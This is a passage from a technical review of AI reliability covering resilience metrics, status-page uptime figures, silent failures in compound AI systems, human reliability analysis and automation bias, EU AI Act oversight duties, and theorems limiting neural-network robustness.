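When expected performance is constant, Re is average performance from the start of the period until recovery ends, as a fraction of normal performance. Suppose the assistant runs normally for 100 hours, delivers nothing for 10, and then climbs steadily back to normal over another 10. F is 0, R is 0.5, and Re is 105/120, or about 0.88. If stored manuals keep performance from falling below 60% of normal, and it declines steadily to that level over the first 10 hours and recovers steadily over the next 10, F and R are both 0.8 and Re is 116/120, or about 0.97.

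Assistants that fail in very different ways can have the same average score. One that runs for 1,980 hours and then stops working for 20 scores 0.99, and so does one that runs for 180 hours and then works at 90% for 20. The first scores well because it rarely fails, which is reliability, and the second because it fails mildly. Poulin and Kane cite earlier researchers who warned against relying on single metrics because dissimilar curves can produce equal scores. The formula also lets a later improvement offset an earlier loss, since R has no upper limit, even though a better model next month doesn't help the technician who followed the wrong procedure this month.

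Ayyub says that the evaluation depends first on how engineers define performance. Mishra and colleagues define AI performance as accuracy, precision and overall efficacy, which makes it a measure of quality.

### The AI Resilience Index

Mishra and colleagues also propose an index of their own:

ARI = recovery rate / frequency of failures

They give no units, but both are most naturally read as rates per hour. If the system runs for an average of M hours between failures and takes an average of D hours to recover, the recovery rate is 1/D, the failure frequency is 1/M, and the index is M/D. That is the number of hours up for each hour down, or the odds that the system is up at a random moment. If A is the fraction of time the system is up, ARI = A/(1 − A).

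An assistant that fails once in 500 running hours and takes half an hour to fix has an index of 2/0.002, or 1,000, which corresponds to an uptime of 99.9%. On this reading, the index is uptime on a different scale. It also ignores whether failures are long and rare or short and frequent. A system that goes down for an hour after every 1,000 hours has the same index as one that drops out for 3.6 seconds after every hour. Someone chatting with the assistant might not notice the short dropouts, but an agent partway through a long task might have to start again each time.

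### What status pages count

Mishra and colleagues tried out their framework on the incidents OpenAI posted on its public status page between 1 May and 21 October 2024. They assigned 42 to software, 23 to computing, 14 to the model, 7 to data and 4 to people. These add up to 90, although they report 91. They had to infer from outside the company which subsystem each incident belonged to, and they describe the analysis as subjective and constrained by the available data.

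ChatGPT accounted for 17 of the software incidents in 173 days, or about one every ten days, so the published failure rate of 9.8 "per day" must mean per 100 days. The recovery times are less usable, because Mishra and colleagues give them in whole days, and seven of the nine software components have a mean recovery time of 0. That would make the AI Resilience Index infinite for those components. They don't calculate the index or Re for any of them. Surges in demand rank as ChatGPT's highest-priority risk but have an impact score of 0, probably also because of the rounding, since that score multiplies severity by downtime.

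ChatGPT's failure rate started high and then settled. Mishra and colleagues compare this to the early defects of a new machine, but call the comparison "purely suggestive". That caution is warranted because ChatGPT was already about 18 months old when the sample began.

The main problem is that the case study includes only incidents that OpenAI posted, even though their definition of downtime includes periods of wrong output. If ChatGPT had given worse answers for a week and OpenAI had posted nothing, that week would have counted as free of failures.

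More recent data from the providers have the same limitation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026), OpenAI logged roughly 166 incidents in about nine months, or about 18 a month. The 2024 sample averages 16 a month, so the frequency has changed little, though OpenAI now has many more users and products. The table gives uptime figures from the status pages of Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI (2026). The last two columns convert these figures into hours of downtime per 90 days and the odds of being up, which is the AI Resilience Index as interpreted above.

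| Service | Period | Uptime | Hours down per 90 days | Odds of being up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 98.82% | 25.5 | 84 |
| claude.ai | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.36% | 13.8 | 155 |
| Claude API | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 17.9 | 119 |
| Claude API | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | 11.7 | 184 |
| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 1.9 | 1,110 |
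| OpenAI APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 0.2 | 9,999 |

An API is the interface through which other companies' software calls a model. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) put the Claude API's availability at about 99.05% for the 90 days to late April, which is substandard for business services. Compared with that, Anthropic's June and August figures suggest a gradual improvement.

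These figures can't be used to rank the two companies because they cover different periods and OpenAI notes that it averages over subscription tiers, models and types of error. Surfing Complexity's *Grow fast and overload things*, a blog post from March 2026, reports that OpenAI's own page showed 98.86% uptime for ChatGPT, which would mean about 25 hours of downtime in 90 days instead of two. It is unclear why the figures differ.

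The rules for counting downtime vary too. In *Display historical uptime of components*, Atlassian gives partial outages 30% of the weight of major ones and explains how operators can edit past records. The software company incident.io explains in *Status Pages* that its tool counts "degraded performance" as uptime, so a provider's choice of label can decide whether an incident affects its uptime figure at all. In *Users May Experience Issues Accessing ChatGPT* (2026), a notice from 29 May, OpenAI listed eleven affected components, including login and conversations, and labelled the incident "degraded performance".

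Surfing Complexity attributes much of the trouble to overload, as demand grows faster than providers can predict. This fits the 2024 data, in which seven of ChatGPT's incidents were surges in demand. The post expresses hope that providers are investing in load shedding and other forms of graceful degradation, since they can't always buy more computing power in time.

The incidents that Anthropic posted between 3 and 17 November 2026 involved errors on requests, sign-in, payments, meetings and connections to other companies' software. None concerned whether the answers were right. A status page is a sensible place to report such incidents, but an engineer who builds a resilience curve from it will be measuring only availability.

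### Half of 150 incidents were silent

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, looked for failures that status pages leave out. They collected 150 incident reports on compound AI systems, which combine components such as a search tool, a language model and other software. Of these, 97 came from public post-mortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, and 53 were anonymised reports from businesses. They included only incidents that had a documented cause and had either visibly affected users or alerted the on-call engineer.

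Two researchers independently coded every incident, noting where it began, how it spread, how people detected it and how long that took. They then grouped the causes into 23 failure modes. Retrieval problems were the most common, with 38 incidents, followed by text generation (31), tools (29), the coordination of components (28) and data passing between them (24). The coders' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That was after two rounds of reconciling their differences, so it doesn't measure how well two people would agree without doing so.

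Silent failures, in which the system kept running and passed its health checks while its outputs were wrong, made up 51% of the incidents. They took an average of 4.2 days to detect, about 500 times as long as crashes, which took 12 minutes. In 22% of the incidents, the outputs had the right format, the right data type and an acceptable length, but the wrong content.

In one business, a scheduled job rebuilt the search index with a new embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can compare meanings, but queries still went through the old model. The average similarity between queries and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search tool still returned its usual number of documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant material for nine days, until a user complained.

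The 51% could be too low or too high. Failures that nobody noticed can't appear in incident reports, so silent failures may be more common and last longer than in the reported cases. On the other hand, engineers may be less likely to write up a routine crash than a puzzling fault. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the business reports come from only a few organisations and that the open-source ones are skewed towards two popular toolkits, LangChain and LlamaIndex.

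At least one of the reported incidents is doubtful as described. A confidence threshold supposedly changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 when it passed between a Python program and a TypeScript one, and then failed an equality test. Those are the same number in the standard format that both languages use. The finding that crashes are obvious but wrong answers are not is plausible without this incident, but there is reason for some caution about the exact percentages.

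### Testing the remedies

Paul and Nandy then built a test system with six components, including a search tool, two small language models that served as the generator, and four external tools. They wrote 23 faults, one for each failure mode, such as silently swapping the embedding model or delaying a tool's responses. They ran each fault 100 times with and without each remedy.

| Remedy | What it does | Measured effect |
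|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Cuts off a component after 5 failures in 30 seconds and sends a fallback response | Failures reached 0.4 components on average, down from 3.8 |
| Output quality gate | Checks that retrieved documents are relevant and that the answer agrees with them | Caught 73% of silent degradation |
| Component isolation | Gives each component its own memory and request limits | Failures affected 28% of simultaneous requests, down from 78% |
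| Semantic validator | Checks that values are plausible and that the answer addresses the question | Caught 81% of errors in meaning that passed format checks |
| Typed interface | Enforces an agreed data format between components | Cut integration failures by 92% |

With three or more remedies in place, the system recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes under basic monitoring. Paul and Nandy concede that basic monitoring is a weak baseline, because many teams already retry failed requests automatically. They tested only one design, under controlled conditions, and warn that larger systems will fail in other ways.

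Even without the remedies, the test system recovered in under half an hour, while silent failures in the incident reports went undetected for days, so the test can't have reproduced what made those failures last so long. The test also used faults the researchers already knew about, and a validator may do worse on an error nobody has thought of.

Quality gates added a median of 120 milliseconds to each request, and semantic validators added 80 to 150. False alarms could matter more than the delay, but Paul and Nandy don't report how often they occur. If a validator wrongly flagged 5% of good answers, an assistant with 200 queries a day would produce about ten false warnings, and its users might soon ignore the warnings.

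### An eleven-day failure

Paul and Nandy open with a case in which a system's answer quality, measured by F1, fell from 0.82 to 0.59 and nobody noticed for eleven days. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missing material. An index rebuild had changed how the search tool scaled its numbers, and 40% of the top results became irrelevant, but every health check passed. The paper doesn't identify the system, so the case is best taken as an illustration.

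Suppose that the failure filled the last eleven days of a 30-day month, that quality stayed at 0.59 throughout, and that engineers repaired the fault the moment they learned of it. Then Ti is 19 days, ΔTf is 11 and ΔTr is 0. If performance means uptime, the system lost nothing, F is 1, and

Re = (19 + 1 × 11) / 30 = 1.0

If performance means answer quality, F is 0.59/0.82, or about 0.72, and

Re = (19 + 0.72 × 11) / 30 ≈ 0.90

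So the same month looks either flawless or noticeably impaired, depending on which measure is plotted. An engineer who looked only at uptime would have had no reason to start a repair.

In this example, effort is better spent on detecting the failure sooner than on repairing it faster. Cutting the repair time from 28.7 minutes to 8.4, as the remedies did in the test system, would raise Re for this month by about 0.0001. Noticing the failure after one day instead of eleven would raise Re from 0.90 to 0.99. A silent failure has to be detected before recovery can begin, and detecting it requires some measure of whether the answers are right.

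Simple measures sometimes work. In the nine-day incident, similarity fell to 0.41. Paul and Nandy's quality gate rejects anything below 0.62, so a gate on the same scale would have caught the fault on the first day, but only because the fault happened to disturb the similarity score. The superseded maintenance procedure would probably pass all of their checks on meaning, since the assistant faithfully summarised a relevant document. To catch that error, a check has to compare the document with something outside the assistant, such as the manufacturer's register of current procedures.

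The assistant's owners could also have people grade a random sample of answers. If the F1 scores are treated loosely as the share of correct answers, a daily sample of 50 would normally contain about 41 correct answers, but only about 30 during the eleven-day failure. A drop that large would almost never happen by chance, so the graders would very likely notice it on the first day. A rare error is much harder to find this way. If one query in 1,000 returned a superseded procedure, graders who checked 50 answers a day would wait about 20 days on average for the first example, and they would recognise it only if they knew which procedure was in force.

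## Human factors in building, supervising and relying on AI

The graders who check the assistant's answers, the technicians who follow those answers, and the developers who maintain the document library can also make mistakes. Nuclear engineers have long estimated how often people err at particular tasks, a practice called human reliability analysis. Mishra and colleagues want AI developers to adopt it.

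### Estimating human error

Risk analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use a method called SPAR-H, which *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains in five steps. The guidance is for power plants, but the steps can also be tried on the work of the maintenance technician, who has to decide whether the procedure on the screen is the right one and then carry it out.

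Analysts first split the task into diagnosis and action. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from working out what is happening to deciding to act, and action covers carrying out the decision. Nearly every task involves both, so analysts need a reason to leave one out.

They then rate eight factors: the time available compared with the time needed, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of equipment and displays, fitness for duty, and work processes such as communication and supervision. They count a factor only if there is evidence that it makes a real difference. Whaley and colleagues warn against counting one problem twice. A complex job takes longer, so an analyst who rates it poorly for both complexity and lack of time may exaggerate the risk.

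The third step is the calculation. Each factor has a multiplier, which analysts apply to a nominal error probability. For a simple action, such as turning a dial, the nominal probability is 0.001. Suppose that it is 0.01 for diagnosis, that stress doubles both figures, and that having to choose between similar procedures makes a wrong diagnosis five times as likely:

Diagnosis: 0.01 × 2 × 5 = 0.1

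Action: 0.001 × 2 = 0.002

The sum is 0.102, so the technician gets the job wrong about one time in ten, almost always because of a wrong decision rather than a slip of the hand. With enough bad factors, the product can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H then applies a correction, in which p is the nominal probability and M is the product of the multipliers:

P = pM / (p(M − 1) + 1)

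If M were 200, the uncorrected diagnosis figure would be 2, and the corrected one is 0.67.

In the fourth step, analysts ask whether one error makes the next more likely. Whaley and colleagues attribute this dependence to mindset, since an operator who has misread the situation will probably get every action based on that reading wrong. A checker who stands beside the operator, knows and trusts them, and doesn't fill in a form is likely to make the same mistake. New information from any source can break the dependence.

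The last step sets a minimum probability of 1 in 100,000 for any single error. Below that, events the analysis leaves out, such as the operator having a heart attack, start to matter.

The fourth step is probably the most useful for AI, although SPAR-H applies it to people and equipment in a plant. A technician who reads a fluent, official-looking procedure is likely to picture the job as the assistant presents it. If the procedure is out of date, a date and status on the screen could alert the technician, unless the library wrongly lists it as current.

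The multipliers are harder to transfer because the eight factors do not include the accuracy of an AI adviser or how convincing its mistakes are. An analyst would have to fit these under procedures or displays and borrow multipliers meant for nuclear plants. The original SPAR-H manual did not clearly explain where the multipliers came from, even for nuclear plants. Boring and Blackman (2007) set out to explain this in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*.

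### The Human-Centric AI Reliability Model

Mishra and colleagues build human reliability analysis into the Human-Centric AI Reliability Model, which has four phases. While designing a system, developers list its possible failures and estimate the probabilities of human error. During development, they study how people think through the work, so that the system supports them. Early in deployment, they test the system with people in the loop and check whether users understand what is going on. They use the results to improve the next version. In regular operation, they monitor the system and adapt it as people's behaviour changes.

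They also redraw the bathtub curve with human causes. Early failures come from design mistakes, mislabelled data and poor training of users. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began producing offensive content soon after its release in 2016 because its developers had not foreseen how people would provoke it. In the flat middle, failures come from operating mistakes and unexpected behaviour. Later, the failure rate rises as people lose skills, developers stop updating models, and recommendation systems narrow what they offer in response to users' past choices.

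Real cases can be difficult to sort into these phases. Mishra and colleagues place a fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car in the middle phase because a pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk. But they also say that the system was not adequately trained for such behaviour, which sounds like a design failure and would therefore belong in the early phase.

The model is best understood as a schedule of good practices. It has no equation and doesn't forecast how many errors people will make. But the redrawn curve implies that human-related failures should fall after release, level off and eventually rise. A company could check this by recording such failures over several years, though Mishra and colleagues haven't done so. The few OpenAI incidents they attributed to people all concerned the customer support platform, and they didn't estimate the probability of human error.

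### The ironies of automation

The loss of skill that Mishra and colleagues place at the end of the curve was already a concern in control rooms in the early 1980s. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be.

She starts with designers who consider operators unreliable and try to remove them from the system. The designers make mistakes of their own, and they leave operators whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. Inner Airmanship's *Isn't It Ironic, Don't You Think* (2018) reproduces the passage in which she calls the result "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and says that little thought often goes into supporting the people who must do them.

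Operators of an automated system usually still have to watch it and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved an industrial process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while inexperienced ones made it oscillate around the target. These skills fade without practice, which operators don't get by only watching. Automation therefore removes the easy parts of the job and leaves the hard parts to someone less prepared for them. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) notes that switching from monitoring to controlling also takes time.

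A technician who spent years looking up procedures by hand probably knows where the revision date is and which manufacturers replace their manuals often, but one who has only used the assistant may not. Technicians have an advantage over Bainbridge's operators because a pump that is already switched off can usually wait while someone phones the manufacturer, though this helps only if the technician suspects a problem.

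### Automation bias and calibrated trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to make commission errors, where they follow wrong advice, as the technician did. It can also lead to omission errors, where they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, for example if the assistant left out a safety notice and the technician never looked for one.

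In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and the rest relied on the instruments. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the volunteers were 80 students, split equally between the two conditions. Those without the computer outperformed those who had a very reliable but imperfect one.

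*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compares people's performance on the same events with and without an automated aid. The aid caused omission errors that people wouldn't otherwise have made, but it modestly improved performance on the events where it worked properly. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does.

Skitka and colleagues also found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation missed (omission errors) and to follow its wrong directions (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A plausible reason is that people can learn to question the advice they see, but this doesn't help when the automation gives no warning.

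Researchers disagree about what causes automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses two explanations, mental shortcuts and too much trust. If people are taking a shortcut, an interface that makes checking quick or compulsory should help. If they trust the machine too much, they need better information about how often it is wrong.

Supplying such information is meant to produce calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. The idea is usually credited to a 2004 paper by Lee and See. A technician with calibrated trust might rely on the assistant to find a manual but check whether the manual is in force. An overall error rate isn't enough, because it doesn't show which answers to check. The AI's confidence may not show this either, as Rabanser and colleagues found on one of their benchmarks.

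### What happens when the advice is wrong

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. It tended to outperform both when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Losses were typical in decision tasks, while results were better in tasks that involved creating something.

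An average like this mixes cases in which the AI was right with cases in which it was wrong. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) focuses on what people can still do when the advice is bad. It reanalyses five public experiments with 1,074 participants.

In the chess experiment, 100 people chose moves over 30 rounds with advice from an AI. For one group, the quality of the advice dropped from 80% to 20% after round 20. These players chose good moves 69.6% of the time in the ten rounds before the change, 20.8% in the next five rounds and 32.8% in the last five. Their average over the last ten rounds was 38.5% of their earlier rate. The moves they chose before seeing each round's advice showed no comparable decline, so the harm came from the advice and not from harder positions.

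So at first the players did about as badly as if they had followed every recommendation. They partly adapted, but only 8.3% of the 48 players whose earlier scores were high enough to analyze individually got back to 90% of their previous level. The change was far more abrupt than most real ones, which should have made it easier to notice. The players had only 20 rounds to get used to good advice, whereas a technician may have months.

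In three of the other experiments, people answered first, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The table shows how often they were right when the advice was wrong. The art and dermatology data come from experiments that Küper and colleagues published in 2025, in which each person made 24 judgments and received wrong advice on five.

| Task | Participants | Right before advice | Right after wrong advice |
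|---|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 244 | 51.2% | 34.0% |
| Dermatology | 223 | 51.0% | 43.9% |
| Planning trips | 258 | 47.3% | 45.7% |

The dermatology participants, who had an average of 15.5 years' experience, lost less than half as much as the people judging art. When they had the right answer and the AI contradicted it, they kept their answer about 85% of the time, compared with 67% for art. But their scepticism also led them to reject much of the AI's good advice. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they corrected themselves only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for art. Among the people judging art, too, those who did best against wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right.

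In trip planning, final scores varied greatly with the complexity of the task, but most of the difference was already present in people's first answers, before they saw the advice. Without those first answers, the final scores could have suggested that complexity makes people easier to mislead.

The fifth experiment, with 249 people, tested a tutorial on logical reasoning problems. Among those who had misjudged their own performance, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 to 1.14, but their answers didn't measurably improve when the AI's advice was wrong. This is only indirect evidence about calibrated trust, because the tutorial improved people's estimates of their own performance, not the AI's. Liu cites a more direct result from Tatasciore and Loft, who found in 2025 that making automation more transparent helped people use it accurately, while feedback on their trust added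 little. In another experiment that year, Nair and colleagues found that wrong advice misled people less when they had asked for it than when it appeared unprompted.

Liu developed the measures while looking at these datasets, so they still need testing on new ones. Five wrong recommendations per person are too few to draw strong conclusions about any individual. Still, wrong advice clearly lowered scores in chess, art and dermatology. The drop was smaller in dermatology, but this doesn't show that experience protects people. The tasks and participants differed, and scores fell even less among the trip planners, who came from an online participant pool.

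### Why a better machine can be harder to check

In a hypothetical example, an AI errs in 5% of cases. A reviewer who catches 80% of its errors leaves errors in 1% of cases, while one who has come to trust the AI and catches only 40% leaves them in 3%. If a new version errs in 2% of cases but its reputation lowers the catch rate from 80% to 40%, the final error rate is 1.2%, slightly higher than the 1% with the old version and an attentive reviewer.

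*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an accuracy-trust paradox in which people trust accurate systems more, but people who trust automation more are less likely to detect its failures. Reviewers of accurate systems also get less practice at spotting errors. A reviewer who checks 200 answers a day sees about ten errors daily if the error rate is 5%. If the rate falls to 0.1%, the reviewer sees one error every five days and may forget what to look for.

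The catch rate can fall even if the reviewer stays just as careful. Suppose the machine's 5% error rate consists of obvious errors in 4% of cases, of which the reviewer catches 95%, and errors that look right in 1% of cases, of which the reviewer catches 20%. The overall catch rate is 80%, as before. If developers then fix all the obvious errors, the catch rate drops to 20%. The machine's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, but the rate of errors that get past the reviewer falls only from 1% to 0.8%.

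Reviewers also reject good answers. If the reviewer replaces 2% of the improved machine's correct answers with wrong ones, the error rate rises by almost 2 percentage points. That is more than the machine's original error rate, so the review does net harm even if it catches every real mistake. The pooled experiments up to 2024 are consistent with this, since human-AI combinations tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the human. Review can still be worthwhile when a wrong rejection causes only a short delay and a missed error could injure someone, as is often the case in maintenance.

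### Whether a person supplies the missing understanding

The usual argument for human oversight is that a person supplies understanding that the machine lacks. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, Xu (2026) expects that AI alone will be unable to handle many complex or unfamiliar situations in the foreseeable future, and says that people must retain authority over the final decision in many applications. But Xu also lists ways automation can make people less able to decide well, including by reducing their awareness of the situation and eroding their manual skills.

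Liu's data allow a rough test of the assumption that a human in the loop will normally understand what the machine got wrong. When the AI's advice was wrong, the people judging art had the right answer beforehand only 51% of the time, and they gave it up in about a third of those cases. They therefore corrected the AI's error only about one time in three. For the dermatology participants, the figure was about 44%. The experimenters chose which cases would have wrong advice, so these rates don't apply to everyday use, but they do count against the assumption.

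A person's ability to help also depends on what the machine has misread. When the assistant suggested bypassing the pump's safety cut-out, it had misread the technician's request, and the technician knows best what they meant by "quickest". A technician who recognises the bypass step will see at once that it isn't what they wanted.

The superseded procedure is different because the mistake concerns the outside world, and the technician sees the same document as the assistant. The technician can't tell through general intelligence or common sense that the manufacturer withdrew the procedure last month. Like an automatic check, a person needs separate evidence, such as a service bulletin, a phone call, or a part that doesn't match the diagram. Without it, human review adds little protection, however conscientious the reviewer is.

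### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, as consolidated in July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build them into the product or specify measures that the organisation using it can implement.

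As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system safely. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to over-rely on the system.

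Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal. In the flight experiments, training people about it did not reduce omission errors. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany, who complains that too many people regard human oversight as a panacea. But the article calls for more than awareness, and a provider could reasonably argue that overseers can't interpret an answer correctly unless they can see its source, date and status.

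For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Separate checks matter because two officers who look at a match together may make the same mistake. In the flight experiments, two-person crews did no better than individuals.

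None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened the separate duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they must take measures to support such knowledge.

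Article 14 might not apply to the maintenance assistant. One way for a system to count as high-risk is to be a safety component, but the regulation's recitals exclude systems whose only intended function is to assist users. The provider determines the intended purpose, so a supplier that sells the assistant purely as a tool for finding and summarising documents would have a good case that it isn't a safety component, even though technicians rely on it for work that could injure them.

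## What robustness guarantees

Human reviewers miss many of an AI system's mistakes, so engineers also look for guarantees about the system itself. Some of the most exact guarantees for neural networks concern robustness. For example, engineers can sometimes prove that a classifier will give the same answer after any alteration to an image that changes no pixel by more than a set amount.

### Targets and modifiers

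*Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2025) defines robustness as the philosophers Freiesleben and Grote do. They call the thing that should stay stable the *target* and the thing that changes the *modifier*. A target is robust to a modifier if no change to the modifier within a stated range shifts the target by more than a stated tolerance. The table applies this definition to three kinds of change.

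| Kind of change | Target | Modifier | Range | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | Label given to a road sign | Pixels of the image | Any alteration up to a set size | None |
| Natural shift | Accuracy of an X-ray model | Source of the X-rays | All hospitals that will use it | A drop of two points, say |
| Paraphrase | Procedure the maintenance assistant returns | Wording of the request | All requests with the same meaning | None |

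An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to cause a mistake. In a well-known case, AI models classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign because of a small sticker on it.

Rare cases count as much as common ones for robustness, but not for reliability. If one possible sticker in a million fools a model, the model may rarely fail on ordinary roads, but it isn't robust to stickers, and an attacker will look for the one that works. A second model may be a poor backup, because images designed to fool one model often fool others, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) points out.

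Robustness to one kind of change doesn't guarantee robustness to another. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested versions of CLIP, a model that links images with text, on images with difficult natural variation. Versions trained to resist adversarial changes did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

### Local and global robustness

The usual mathematical guarantee covers the surroundings of a single input. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, call a classifier F locally robust at an input x if it gives the same answer for every input x′ within a distance ε:

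‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ F(x) = F(x′)

The distance might be the largest change to any one pixel. Engineers can check this property for each image in a test set, but a system in use will mostly receive images that nobody has checked. Its users therefore need global robustness, which also covers new inputs.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of global robustness, according to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024). Under Hornischer's definition, a behaviour is globally robust if, whenever the model shows it on a realistic input, the model also shows it on all relevantly similar inputs. For example, if the behaviour is labelling an image as a 2, then for every realistic image the model labels as a 2, it must also label all relevantly similar images as 2s.

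### Why a fixed margin can't hold everywhere

Hornischer proves that this is too much to ask under three assumptions:

- Realistic inputs are connected, so gradual changes can turn any one of them into any other without producing an unrealistic input on the way.
- Two inputs count as similar if the distance between them is below a fixed threshold, ε.
- A behaviour is trustworthy only if it is globally robust.

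It follows that the only trustworthy behaviours are those that the model shows on every input or on none.

To see why, suppose a handwritten 2 changes gradually into a 3 along a path 5 units long, and ε is 0.1. If we divide the path into 51 equal steps, each image is about 0.098 from the next. The model labels the first image a 2. If this behaviour is robust, the model must also label the second image a 2, because it is less than 0.1 away. The second image is also a realistic input, so the same requirement applies to the image after it. After 51 steps, the model must label the last image a 2, although it is plainly a 3. A model that labels the 3 correctly must therefore violate the requirement somewhere along the path.

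Hornischer compares this to an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Williamson divided a morning, in which a person goes from feeling cold at dawn to feeling hot at noon, into millisecond steps to argue that people aren't always in a position to know how they feel.

The proof works for any similarity that links all inputs in a chain, so it can apply to paraphrase too. A technician might ask how to "restart the pump", "start the pump", "start up the pump" or "commission the pump". Each request is close in meaning to the one before, but commissioning a new pump requires a different procedure from restarting an old one. An assistant that never changed its answer between neighbouring requests would give all four the same answer, which would be wrong for the first or the last.

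Even given the theorem, a model could be robust for almost every image it receives in practice. The failures could be confined to a few images near the middle of the path, which people can't classify confidently either. The assumption that realistic inputs are connected is also questionable. If nobody ever writes a digit halfway between a 2 and a 3, the realistic images may form separate clusters, and the model then only has to behave uniformly within each cluster. Hornischer accepts that this uniformity is harmless, even welcome, when the clusters match the categories. It is a problem in tasks where examples of different categories lie within ε of each other.

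### Four principles that can't all hold

Hornischer's main theorem drops the assumptions about distance and connected inputs. It relies on four principles that seem reasonable on most accounts of robustness. In the table, B is a behaviour, and □B means that the model shows B robustly.

| Principle | Statement | Example: recognising a 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Factivity | □B implies B | If the model robustly calls an image a 7, it calls it a 7 |
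| Robustness | If B is trustworthy, B implies □B | If the model calls an image a 7, it does so robustly |
| Countermodels | If B is trustworthy and absent on some input, then □(not B) holds on some input | There is an image, such as a clear 2, that the model robustly doesn't call a 7 |
| Moore-closure | If B is trustworthy, so is "B or □(not B)" | It is also trustworthy that nobody can trick the model into seeing a 7 |

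Here, saying that someone can "trick" the model on an image means that the model doesn't call that image a 7 but does call some similar image a 7.

Suppose someone can trick the model on some image. Moore-closure implies that immunity to tricks is a trustworthy behaviour, and it is absent on this image. Countermodels then implies that there is an image X on which this immunity is robustly absent, meaning that someone can trick the model on X and on every image similar to X. But someone can trick the model on an image only if the model doesn't call that image a 7. So the model doesn't call X or any image similar to X a 7, which leaves no image that could be used to trick it on X. This contradicts the claim that someone can trick it on X.

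The model is therefore immune on every image. If it labels even one image similar to a given image as a 7, it must also label the given image as a 7, and by the Robustness principle it must then label everything similar to the given image as a 7. So no boundary can separate 7s from similar images that aren't 7s. Hornischer's proof adapts the logician Frederic Fitch's 1963 result that if every truth can be known, every truth is already known, replacing knowledge with robustness.

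### Ways out and what they cost

Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to give up a principle. Hornischer examines what happens under three definitions of robustness.

Uniform robustness uses the same threshold for every input, as in the simple theorem. It satisfies all four principles, so no category boundary can run through a cluster of connected inputs. This definition therefore suits only tasks with cleanly separated categories.

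Under input-dependent robustness, each input needs some margin, but the margin can shrink as the input approaches a boundary. This blocks the chain from 2 to 3, because the permitted steps also shrink and need never cross the boundary. Countermodels fails because the images on which someone can trick the model lie exactly on the boundary, which has no thickness. But this makes the guarantee almost empty. Suppose a neural network scores each image and calls it a stop sign if the score exceeds 0.9. The score normally varies continuously with the pixels, so even an image that scores 0.9001 has some tiny margin, and so the classifier counts as robust however badly its developers trained it. Requiring a minimum margin would bring back uniform robustness.

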